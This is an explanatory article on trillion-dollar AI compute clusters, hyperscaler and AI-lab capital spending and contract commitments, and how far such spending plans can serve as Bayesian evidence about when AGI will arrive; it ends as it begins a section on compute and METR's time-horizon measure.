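# Trillion-dollar AI compute clusters and what planned spending says about when AGI will arrive

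## What a trillion-dollar cluster is, and how a spending plan can be evidence about AGI

A trillion-dollar cluster is a hypothetical collection of computer chips, costing a trillion dollars or more, that a company would use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. The largest AI site now running cost a few per cent of that amount. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase in 2024 in "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", chapter IIIa of his essay *Situational Awareness*. People now use the phrase loosely for several kinds of very large spending on AI.

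Some of them treat that spending as evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. They reason that companies with inside knowledge of the technology would not spend this much unless they expected something very large, and soon. The strength of this evidence depends on what the companies are buying and what other reasons they might have for buying it.

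### Compute, clusters and gigawatts

An AI model learns by running enormous numbers of calculations over text, images and other data, a process called training. It needs further calculations every time someone uses it, which is called inference. "Compute" is the capacity to run these calculations. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The compute used for the most advanced models grows about fivefold a year.

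Specialised chips do this work, many of them from the American company Nvidia. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in "H100-equivalents", taking the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 as the unit. A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can train one model together. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses the chips. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. Its ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, notes that a whole site is not necessarily used for a single training run. A site can hold several clusters, or it can be used to run chatbots instead of training models.

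The usual measure of a site's size is electric power. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough for around a million American homes. Some published figures count only the computing hardware ("IT power"), while others include cooling and other overheads ("facility power"), which Epoch AI estimates add 20–50%. At the end of November 2026, the largest known AI data centre by IT power was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Musk's SpaceXAI, at about 1.25 GW.

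Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, including land, construction labour and cooling. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI also models the yearly cost of a typical 1 GW site at about $8.5 billion, by spreading the purchase price over the equipment's working life and adding the cost of capital, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. This estimate ranges from about $13 billion if the chips last three years to about $7 billion if they last seven.

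Most of the largest sites belong to a few companies known as hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the best-known models, rent much of their compute from companies like these.

### Three different trillions

Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars would buy a single cluster around 2030, which would draw about 100 GW, more than a fifth of US electricity production. Other projections for that year are much smaller. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extended past growth to June 2030 and projected a leading system with 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a 9 GW power requirement. Existing clusters are smaller still. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page put that site's capital cost at $35.8 billion in August 2026, about 1/28 of a trillion dollars.

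The biggest single-site plans do not reach $1 trillion either. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a campus about eight times the size of Colossus 2. At Epoch AI's typical costs, it would cost between $300 billion and $440 billion, depending on which measure of power the lease uses. Aschenbrenner's figures of $1 trillion and 100 GW no longer match at these costs. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, 100 GW would cost $3 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy about 33 GW.

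A trillion dollars can also mean the whole industry's investment in one year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion on capex in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. That money is spread across many sites and several owners, and some of it isn't for AI. Aschenbrenner distinguished annual investment from the cost of a cluster, and his essay projects that total AI investment will pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, about three years before any single cluster costs that much.

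Some figures cover what one company plans to spend over many years. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI raised its own compute total by $256 billion between a February figure and a July presentation to investors. Other totals count signed contracts instead of plans. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count from the investors' website AIStockWire, lists $730 billion of contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. The count is rough because it takes contracts at face value and includes sums that are only upper limits, but it is good enough to show the order of magnitude.

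The trillion dollars due to be spent in 2026 is the combined capex of the nine companies TrendForce tracks, whereas the trillion-dollar cluster is a single project expected four years later. Colossus 2, a cluster that exists today, cost less than 4% of that combined capex. Adding the nine companies' capex to OpenAI's commitments would count some spending twice. OpenAI has promised Oracle about $300 billion, and Oracle is one of the nine companies, so the chips it buys to serve that contract count toward both totals.

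The confusion also makes the inference about AGI unreliable. Customer demand would be a poor explanation for spending a trillion dollars on one networked machine, since a company can serve its customers from many separate sites. Such spending would suggest that the company believes training one enormous model is worth almost any price. A trillion dollars a year across nine companies with large existing businesses has many more possible explanations. A ten-year total is weak evidence of spending in any particular year, especially if the company can cancel part of it.

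### From a plan to a date

In AGI forecasting, a timeline is a person's or firm's probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Few companies publish one, so outsiders try to infer it from spending. Economists call this method revealed preference, which means working out what people believe or want from what they pay for. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the big technology firms' investment as "an implicit forecast" and list it alongside expert surveys and prediction markets.

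The inference from a spending plan to when AGI will arrive has two steps, and either can fail on its own. The first goes from the plan to what the planners believe. This fails if they would have made the same plan without that belief. Sarma and colleagues give two reasons they might. A firm that doubts transformative AI is close may still spend because letting a rival get there first would be a catastrophe for it, and the hyperscalers may have few other attractive uses for so much money. An announcement is also weaker evidence than a binding commitment, meaning a contract, lease or order that costs the buyer money to abandon.

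The next step in the inference is from what the planners believe to what is true. This step has some merit, because the companies see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders don't. But they also sell the product, and the firms that invest most are often the ones with the boldest public forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that such forecasts and budgets reinforce each other instead of confirming each other independently. An executive who predicts AGI by 2028 and then signs for the data centres has expressed one opinion and backed it with money.

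A spending plan is more direct evidence of when the planners expect to sell AI's services than of when a laboratory will first have AGI, because data centres earn most of their money through use. The RAND review distinguishes between when a capable system first exists, when it is widely used and when it affects the economy. In one survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which depends on deployment as well as capability.

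Spending can also bring AGI nearer whether or not the buyers expect it soon, because more chips allow larger training runs and more experiments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, some of which use a lot of compute, and that more compute in the initial training still helps. Single sites are growing fast enough for this to matter. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

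A spending plan's physical effect on AI progress is separate from what it reveals about beliefs. A plan that a company later abandons may still have revealed what its leaders believed, even though it adds no chips. A finished data centre adds chips regardless of what its owner believed, but it speeds up research only if someone uses it for research. A forecaster who predicts an AGI date by extending the growth of compute has already assumed that someone will pay for it, so treating a plan that merely keeps up with the trend as new evidence would count the same spending twice.

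### How far a plan should move a reader

Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. A vast spending plan is therefore weak evidence that a company expects AGI if a company that doesn't expect it would probably have made the same plan.

As an invented example, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a company expects AGI within five years. Companies that expect it would plan a trillion-dollar cluster 90% of the time, and companies that don't would plan one 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 companies, 300 would expect AGI, and 270 of those would plan a cluster. Of the 700 that don't expect it, 420 would plan one anyway. So 270 of the 690 companies with plans expect AGI, and learning of a company's plan raises the reader's estimate from 30% to 39%.

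Now suppose that planners who do not expect AGI would make the plan only 10% of the time. They produce 70 plans instead of 420, and 270 of the 340 plans come from companies that expect AGI. That is 79%. The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is shortest in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the plan = odds before × (chance of the plan if they expect AGI ÷ chance of the plan if they do not)

The starting odds are 3 to 7, and the multiplier is 1.5 in one case and 9 in the other. The plan has the same size and schedule in both. The multipliers differ only because of what companies without the belief would have done, and press releases don't include that information.

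These percentages describe only what the planners expect, and estimating the chance of AGI itself takes more assumptions. Suppose the reader gives AGI within five years a 25% chance, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the planners expect it if it is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. (Together these give the 30% from before.) Learning for certain that the planners expect AGI would raise the reader's estimate of the chance of AGI to 50%, and learning that they do not would lower it to 14%. The plan leaves the reader uncertain about what the planners expect, so the estimate falls between these two, at 28% in the weak case and 43% in the strong one. This assumes that the plan bears on AGI only through the planners' beliefs, and so leaves out the physical route. Even in the strong case, where the chance that the planners expect AGI rises from 30% to 79%, the chance of AGI rises less than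 half as much, from 25% to 43%.

Most of the disagreement over AI spending is about that 60% or 10%, which depends on why these companies plan to spend so much. One explanation is that their leaders expect AGI within a few years and want the machines ready when it comes. Another is that rivalry and hype drive the plans, because no company dares to fall behind and big announcements attract capital. The third is that ordinary customer demand for AI services exceeds what existing chips can supply.

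These reasons can all apply to one company at once. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced $110 billion of new investment, gives surging demand from consumers, developers and businesses as the reason the company needs compute. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it has rivals with the same customers and goal.

For the same reason, a good argument that rivalry or demand could explain the plan is not evidence against expected AGI. Suppose someone showed that customers' orders alone would have produced the plan 90% of the time. The two chances in the example would then be equal, the multiplier would be 1, and the reader's estimate would return to 30%.

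## How the plans grew, and how much of the money is committed

Aschenbrenner estimates that the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $500 million. Within two years the press was reporting plans at least 200 times as large. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was looking for investors in a project that might need up to $7 trillion to expand the world's chip factories, with power and data centres to match. That was about 30 times what the five largest American builders of data centres spent on capex that year. In March The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a single $100 billion supercomputer that could start up in 2028. Neither figure came from a signed contract.

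### Aschenbrenner's cluster table

In his June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner projected this growth from GPT-4's cluster, multiplying its computing power by ten every two years, which was roughly the recent trend for training runs.

| Year | Compute relative to GPT-4's cluster | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power | Roughly as much power as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
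| 2024 | 10 times | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 100 times | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 1,000 times | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium-sized US state |
| 2030 | 10,000 times | 100 million | $1 trillion or more | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Every row has one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent, but cost rises more slowly than the number of chips. It falls from $50,000 per H100-equivalent in the first row to $10,000 in the last, so the schedule relies on computing becoming five times cheaper in eight years. Because the power per H100-equivalent stays fixed, the cost per gigawatt also has to fall fivefold, from $50 billion to $10 billion.

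The cost per gigawatt hasn't fallen. Epoch AI's typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is close to Aschenbrenner's own starting point. Newer chips do more calculations per watt but also cost more, so progress has probably increased the computing in each gigawatt rather than made a gigawatt cheaper. At that price, a trillion dollars would buy the 100 million H100-equivalents in the 2030 row only if each ran on about 230 watts instead of 1,000.

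Because of this mismatch, whether the industry is on Aschenbrenner's schedule depends on whether you compare dollars, chips or watts. Colossus 2, at 1.25 GW and $35.8 billion, fits the 2026 row on both power and cost. OpenAI's 10 GW campus in Ohio would match the power in the 2028 row, but Deutscher reports that OpenAI expects construction to run through 2032.

### From Stargate to the totals of 2026

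In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The Information had used the same name for the earlier $100 billion project. OpenAI later described Stargate as 10 GW of capacity, which works out to $50 billion per gigawatt. The plan was spread over many sites, so even if completed, Stargate would not be a single cluster of the kind Aschenbrenner described.

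OpenAI's totals then went up, down and up again. In November 2025 Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030, which Stan says it presented as a moderation. By July the projection had risen to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). In a presentation prepared the same month for a computing deal, OpenAI gave a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030.

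| Date | What the total covers | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate | $500 billion | four years | $125 billion |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's commitments, according to Altman | $1.4 trillion | eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's compute target | $600 billion | to 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's compute projection, as reported | $750 billion | to 2030 | $150 billion |
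| July 2026 | OpenAI's computing power and infrastructure | $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations | $900.9 billion | to 2045 | $106 billion to the end of 2030 |

(The averages for February and the first July figure assume that spending starts in 2026.)

The $1.4 trillion plan Altman described in November covered eight years and the $856 billion July plan covers five, so their yearly averages are almost the same. If OpenAI expected its spending to rise each year, the November average would include expensive years after 2030 that the July total leaves out, and the July plan would be bigger over the years both cover. The February figure looks like a real cut, though a short-lived one. Stan warns that it may cover a narrower category of spending than the $856 billion, so part of the later increase could come from counting more kinds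 of spending.

These totals come from executives' statements and leaked presentations. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026), while Anthropic has published its prospectus (Form S-1), which American companies file with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Information about what Anthropic owes is therefore much better.

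The first public figures for Anthropic's largest contracts were in gigawatts. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for up to 5 GW of capacity built on Amazon's Trainium chips, and for Broadcom to supply about 3.5 GW of Google's chips between 2027 and 2031. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's account, puts the disclosed value of these two deals and a third with SpaceX at about $145 billion. On 10 November Anthropic reported obligations of $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

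Much of that increase comes from better disclosure rather than new contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) was based on the first version of the prospectus, from October. A week later, Anthropic published an amendment with a total of $895.4 billion. This was about $330 billion higher mainly because the October version had left the overall total blank, as *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) explains. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud did rise that week, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

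SpaceX, whose AI division owns Colossus 2, now also rents out compute. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed a series of deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029, and the May contract covers both Colossus clusters. The largest AI data centre now running therefore serves a competitor of its owner, so its size is poor evidence of how large a model Musk intends to train.

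### What the companies have spent

Capex is firmer than any of these totals because companies report it after they have spent the money. Wachter and Wachter collected it from five firms' filings in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). The table below adds the four largest firms' October guidance for 2026, taken from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Oracle's 2026 figure comes from Wachter and Wachter, as do all the 2027 figures, which are their own estimates because no company has given formal guidance for that year.

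| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for years ending in June, but its guidance is for calendar 2026, so the table exaggerates Microsoft's latest increase. This doesn't change the overall pattern. Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, rose by half in 2024 and by more than two-thirds in 2025, and is on course to double in 2026.

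Some of the money pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex. Wachter and Wachter use the 2022 total of $155 billion as a pre-boom baseline. If the firms would have kept spending that much each year without the boom, it added about $226 billion in 2025 and will add more than $600 billion in 2026.

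Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have already spent most of what they planned for 2026. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Another quarter at that pace would bring the total within their current guidance of $720–740 billion. That guidance is roughly $80–100 billion higher than in January, when their plans for the year totaled about $640 billion.

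The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a combined trillion dollars, and Wachter and Wachter's estimates for them total $985 billion. These forecasts depend more on the AI laboratories' plans than they appear to. Wachter and Wachter support their Amazon figure partly with the capacity Amazon has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic, and their Alphabet figure with contracts to supply Google's chips. If OpenAI or Anthropic cut its orders, the spending forecasts for the companies that supply its computing capacity would probably fall too.

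The capex figures in the table also leave out some construction. They exclude xAI and four smaller data-centre owners, whose 2025 capex Wachter and Wachter put at $38 billion. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Texas and Louisiana that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Capex understates commitments most for Anthropic, which spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

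### From announcement to working building

The plans differ in what it would cost to abandon them. The table runs from the least firm to the most.

| Stage | Example | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Stargate's $500 billion | Embarrassment |
| Letter of intent | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI | Little or nothing |
| Option or ceiling | OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, up to $22.4 billion | Nothing on the part it never orders |
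| Contract with an exit clause | Anthropic's May 2026 contract with SpaceX, up to $45 billion | About $3.75 billion |
| Lease on an unfinished site | OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio | Potentially very large, but Nvidia may bear much of it |
| Purchase contract with a minimum | Anthropic's $276.2 billion to three cloud companies | The minimum, as capacity arrives |
| Working building | Colossus 2, $35.8 billion | The owner has already spent the money |

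*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) says that the commitments announced for Stargate and for Terafab, a chip-making project of Musk's companies, exceed any previous industrial buildout. This claim compares what companies have announced with what earlier industries built.

Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI is the clearest case of a plan that shrank. The companies signed it in September 2025 for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed them. When OpenAI raised $110 billion five months later, Nvidia's share was $30 billion, which was $70 billion less than the letter's maximum. Neither company broke a contract, so it would have been a mistake to count the full $100 billion as committed.

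Even a signed contract can commit a company to much less than its headline value. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, or $45 billion. But according to inter.capital, either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is committed to only about three months' payments, or 8% of the total. SpaceX can also use the clause to take its clusters back.

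The Ohio lease is harder to get out of, but OpenAI may not bear the cost of doing so. Deutscher reports that Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 GW and has agreed to cover the losses of the campus's owner, SB Energy, if OpenAI gives up the lease and nobody else takes it. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of any loss on the sale. The lease is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's beliefs than a 20-year lease would normally be. Nvidia's guarantee is some evidence of what Nvidia expects, though Nvidia also has an interest in the project because it sells the chips.

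Anthropic's minimum payments are firmer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. It pays only as the cloud providers deliver that capacity, so if a data centre is late, the payment is too. Such delays have already affected Microsoft, which cut its 2026 capex guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late with capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeded supply.

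Other parts of Anthropic's total are less firmly committed. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's note from AdValorem, reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing was in arrangements that had termination rights or depended on conditions not yet met. The remaining $681.6 billion was not subject to either.

Of the later total of $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and about $381 billion more by the end of 2030, or roughly $117 billion a year. The remaining half is spread over the following 15 years, at about $30 billion a year. Contract lengths could explain this drop, so it isn't good evidence that something decisive is expected around 2030. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

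A company may also sign a long contract because it is cheaper, not because it is confident about the distant future. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that this cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. At those prices, a company that was sure only of the next two years might still sign for five. On the other hand, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If it has kept to that rule, its commitments are smaller than its leaders' central expectations would justify.

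OpenAI's disclosed contracts fall short of its planned spending. The Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimated that they imply $614 billion of infrastructure spending by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The contracts include about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, mostly over five to eight years. Moerdler's estimate is $242 billion, or 28%, below the $856 billion in the July presentation, though the presentation may count costs that he left out. His estimate also assumes that every project goes ahead on time, in which case OpenAI's yearly spending would peak at $184 billion in 2031.

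Alphabet has the largest total of any single company, at $1.08 trillion, but this includes spending on more than AI. Purchase commitments account for $924 billion and cover video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity, according to the company's quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The remaining $152 billion consists of leases that have not begun and other obligations, including $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases.

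The total excludes $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, under which Alphabet would have to pay only if those companies or their tenants failed to. Customers have signed contracts that should bring Alphabet $567.7 billion in revenue. Alphabet's commitments overlap with those of customers such as Anthropic, much as Oracle's capex overlaps with OpenAI's.

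### Cash and borrowing

Until recently the largest builders could pay for all this from their profits. The usual test is free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft had negative free cash flow.

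Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter. Data centres were the main cause, but the company also paid a $5.2 billion European fine and bought inventory for a new business selling its own AI chips. Amazon's position is worse. Chittum reports that its free cash flow over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

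If the four firms spend a trillion dollars in 2027, their capex will rise by about $270 billion, more than four times their combined free cash flow over the past year. Unless their operations bring in a lot more cash, they will have to borrow, sell assets or shares, or get other companies to build for them. Oracle arranged a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to pay for the next year's construction. Microsoft has increasingly used leases. According to Wachter and Wachter, those it had signed but not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

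The AI laboratories have much less cash of their own. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It expects its free cash flow from 2026 to 2030 to total minus $278 billion, compared with the minus $305 billion it projected in May. The forecast improved despite a larger compute bill because partners are paying for much of the construction. OpenAI's cash flow excludes their spending, so the improvement does not mean that the whole project costs less.

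Anthropic was close to breaking even in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due on its contracts in the year to September 2027. Revenue therefore has to keep growing just to cover those payments, before Anthropic pays its staff. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, which Anthropic can't do with its own contracts.

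Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before expenses, enough to cover only about ten months of the payments due.

A company can also be set up to do the borrowing. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for such a company, which would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The arrangement was reportedly meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. The lenders would rely on Anthropic's rent or, if it stopped paying, on the resale value of the used chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, would protect most of the lenders against a fall in that value.

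Moerdler sees little near-term contract risk for the biggest cloud companies. He worries more about specialist suppliers that rely on expensive borrowing and constant demand for rented chips, because they could struggle once compute is no longer scarce.

Sarma and colleagues doubted that investment reflects a belief in AGI, partly because the hyperscalers may have few other attractive uses for their money. That was a better explanation in 2024, when these firms could pay for their data centres and still have large sums to spare. It is a poor explanation for Amazon's investment in late 2026, when the company is spending more than its operations bring in. Amazon must expect a return that justifies the strain on its cash, or fear what would happen if it stopped, but it could have either motive without expecting AGI.

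## The case that the plans point to AGI within a few years

Some people think the companies building data centres expect AGI soon, and that outsiders should take that expectation seriously. The companies' leaders know more about unreleased AI than anyone else, they give dates only a few years away, and they are spending enough to suffer badly if they are wrong. Another argument is that the extra chips could bring AGI sooner even if the people who approved them are wrong about the date.

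### What the spenders know and say

A laboratory's leaders can see unreleased models, and they can also forecast the performance of models they have not yet trained. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts its training data, and this measure, called the loss, falls by about the same fraction each time they double the compute. They call such regularities scaling laws. A company can train several small models, extend the line through their results, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. Outsiders can do this only with the results that companies publish.

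This advantage is smaller for predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues consider it unclear how loss and benchmark scores relate to general intelligence, so a laboratory may know quite precisely what its next model's loss will be without knowing whether that model could run a business. They also write that people in the same organisations who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If the internal data clearly pointed to a date, insiders would probably agree more.

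Several AI leaders have given dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, Amodei predicted at Davos in January 2026 that models would match Nobel laureates in multiple fields within one to two years. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

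| Who | What they expect or aim for | When | What the company is spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis (Alphabet) | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | $195–205 billion of capex in 2026 |
| Legg (Alphabet) | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 | As above |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Nobel-laureate level in multiple fields | Early 2027 to early 2028 | $70.7 billion due on contracts in the year to September 2027 |
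| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | $856 billion planned for 2026–2030 |

The dates are close together, but they refer to different milestones. An automated AI researcher could exist before AI can do most other jobs. OpenAI's date is also a goal, which a company may set earlier than it expects to finish. Amodei's dates have moved a little later. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, but Amodei's range of one to two years from January 2026 extends to early 2028.

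Anthropic is the best example for the argument from belief. Its chief executive gives one of the earliest dates for AGI, and its contracts for the coming year cost slightly more than its current annualised revenue. Alphabet spends far more, but its large, profitable business could survive a mistake. Most of the money at both companies belongs to shareholders and lenders rather than to the people making the forecasts. Even so, a big enough error could ruin Anthropic, so its leaders have a strong reason to form their beliefs carefully.

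Amazon spends more than any other company in the table, but partly to supply OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting it as another well-informed company that has independently concluded AGI is near would therefore count those laboratories' beliefs twice.

### RAND's "market weight signal"

Sarma and colleagues call the big technology firms' investment a "market weight signal". They think it deserves attention because earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI never attracted this much money. The largest came in the 1980s, when companies built expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. Its most ambitious project was Cyc, a hand-built store of knowledge, which received about $500 million over a decade. Sarma and colleagues put current spending at more than $300 billion a year as of 2025, over a hundred times as much.

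They compare one year of spending by several companies with ten years of spending on one project. A single site would be a closer match for Cyc. Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, about 70 times as much as Cyc before adjusting for inflation. So investors have far more at stake than they did in the 1980s, which gives them more reason to check their beliefs but no method for predicting a technology that nobody has built.

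Sarma and colleagues discount planned spending as evidence of when AGI will arrive because forecasts and budgets influence each other, companies fear their rivals, and they lack other uses for the money. Defenders can answer the first objection by noting that forecasters who don't run data centres have also moved their dates earlier. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. Capital spending at the five largest builders was flat between those years, so the researchers weren't reacting to a spending boom. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

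That answer supports the direction of the change better than it supports the date. The 2023 survey's median is about two decades later than the executives' dates. Metaculus forecasts are closer to those dates, but they use an easier test for AGI than many definitions, and the later ones could partly reflect the same spending and public statements.

Defenders can reply that fear of a rival's AGI makes sense only if someone might reach AGI fairly soon. That's true, but the chance doesn't have to be high. Suppose a rival's AGI would destroy $2 trillion of a company's value, and $200 billion of spending would prevent the loss. The spending is worthwhile if the company thinks the rival has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. A company that spends for this reason takes AGI seriously, but it may still think AGI is probably decades away. Companies can also race because they fear losing ordinary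 customers, and that fear isn't evidence about AGI.

The idea that companies are building because they have no other use for their cash is less convincing now that construction strains the largest builders' cash flow, and it never applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, which had to persuade investors to pay for their compute. Defenders therefore have good answers to some of the doubts about whether leaders are sincere. These answers suggest that several leaders see a substantial probability of AGI in the next few years, but they don't show that those leaders are right.

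### How more compute could bring AGI nearer

The argument from cause needs an estimate of how much difference compute makes. The research organisation METR measures AI agents by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute used to develop AI also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects how the time horizon would change if compute grew more slowly.

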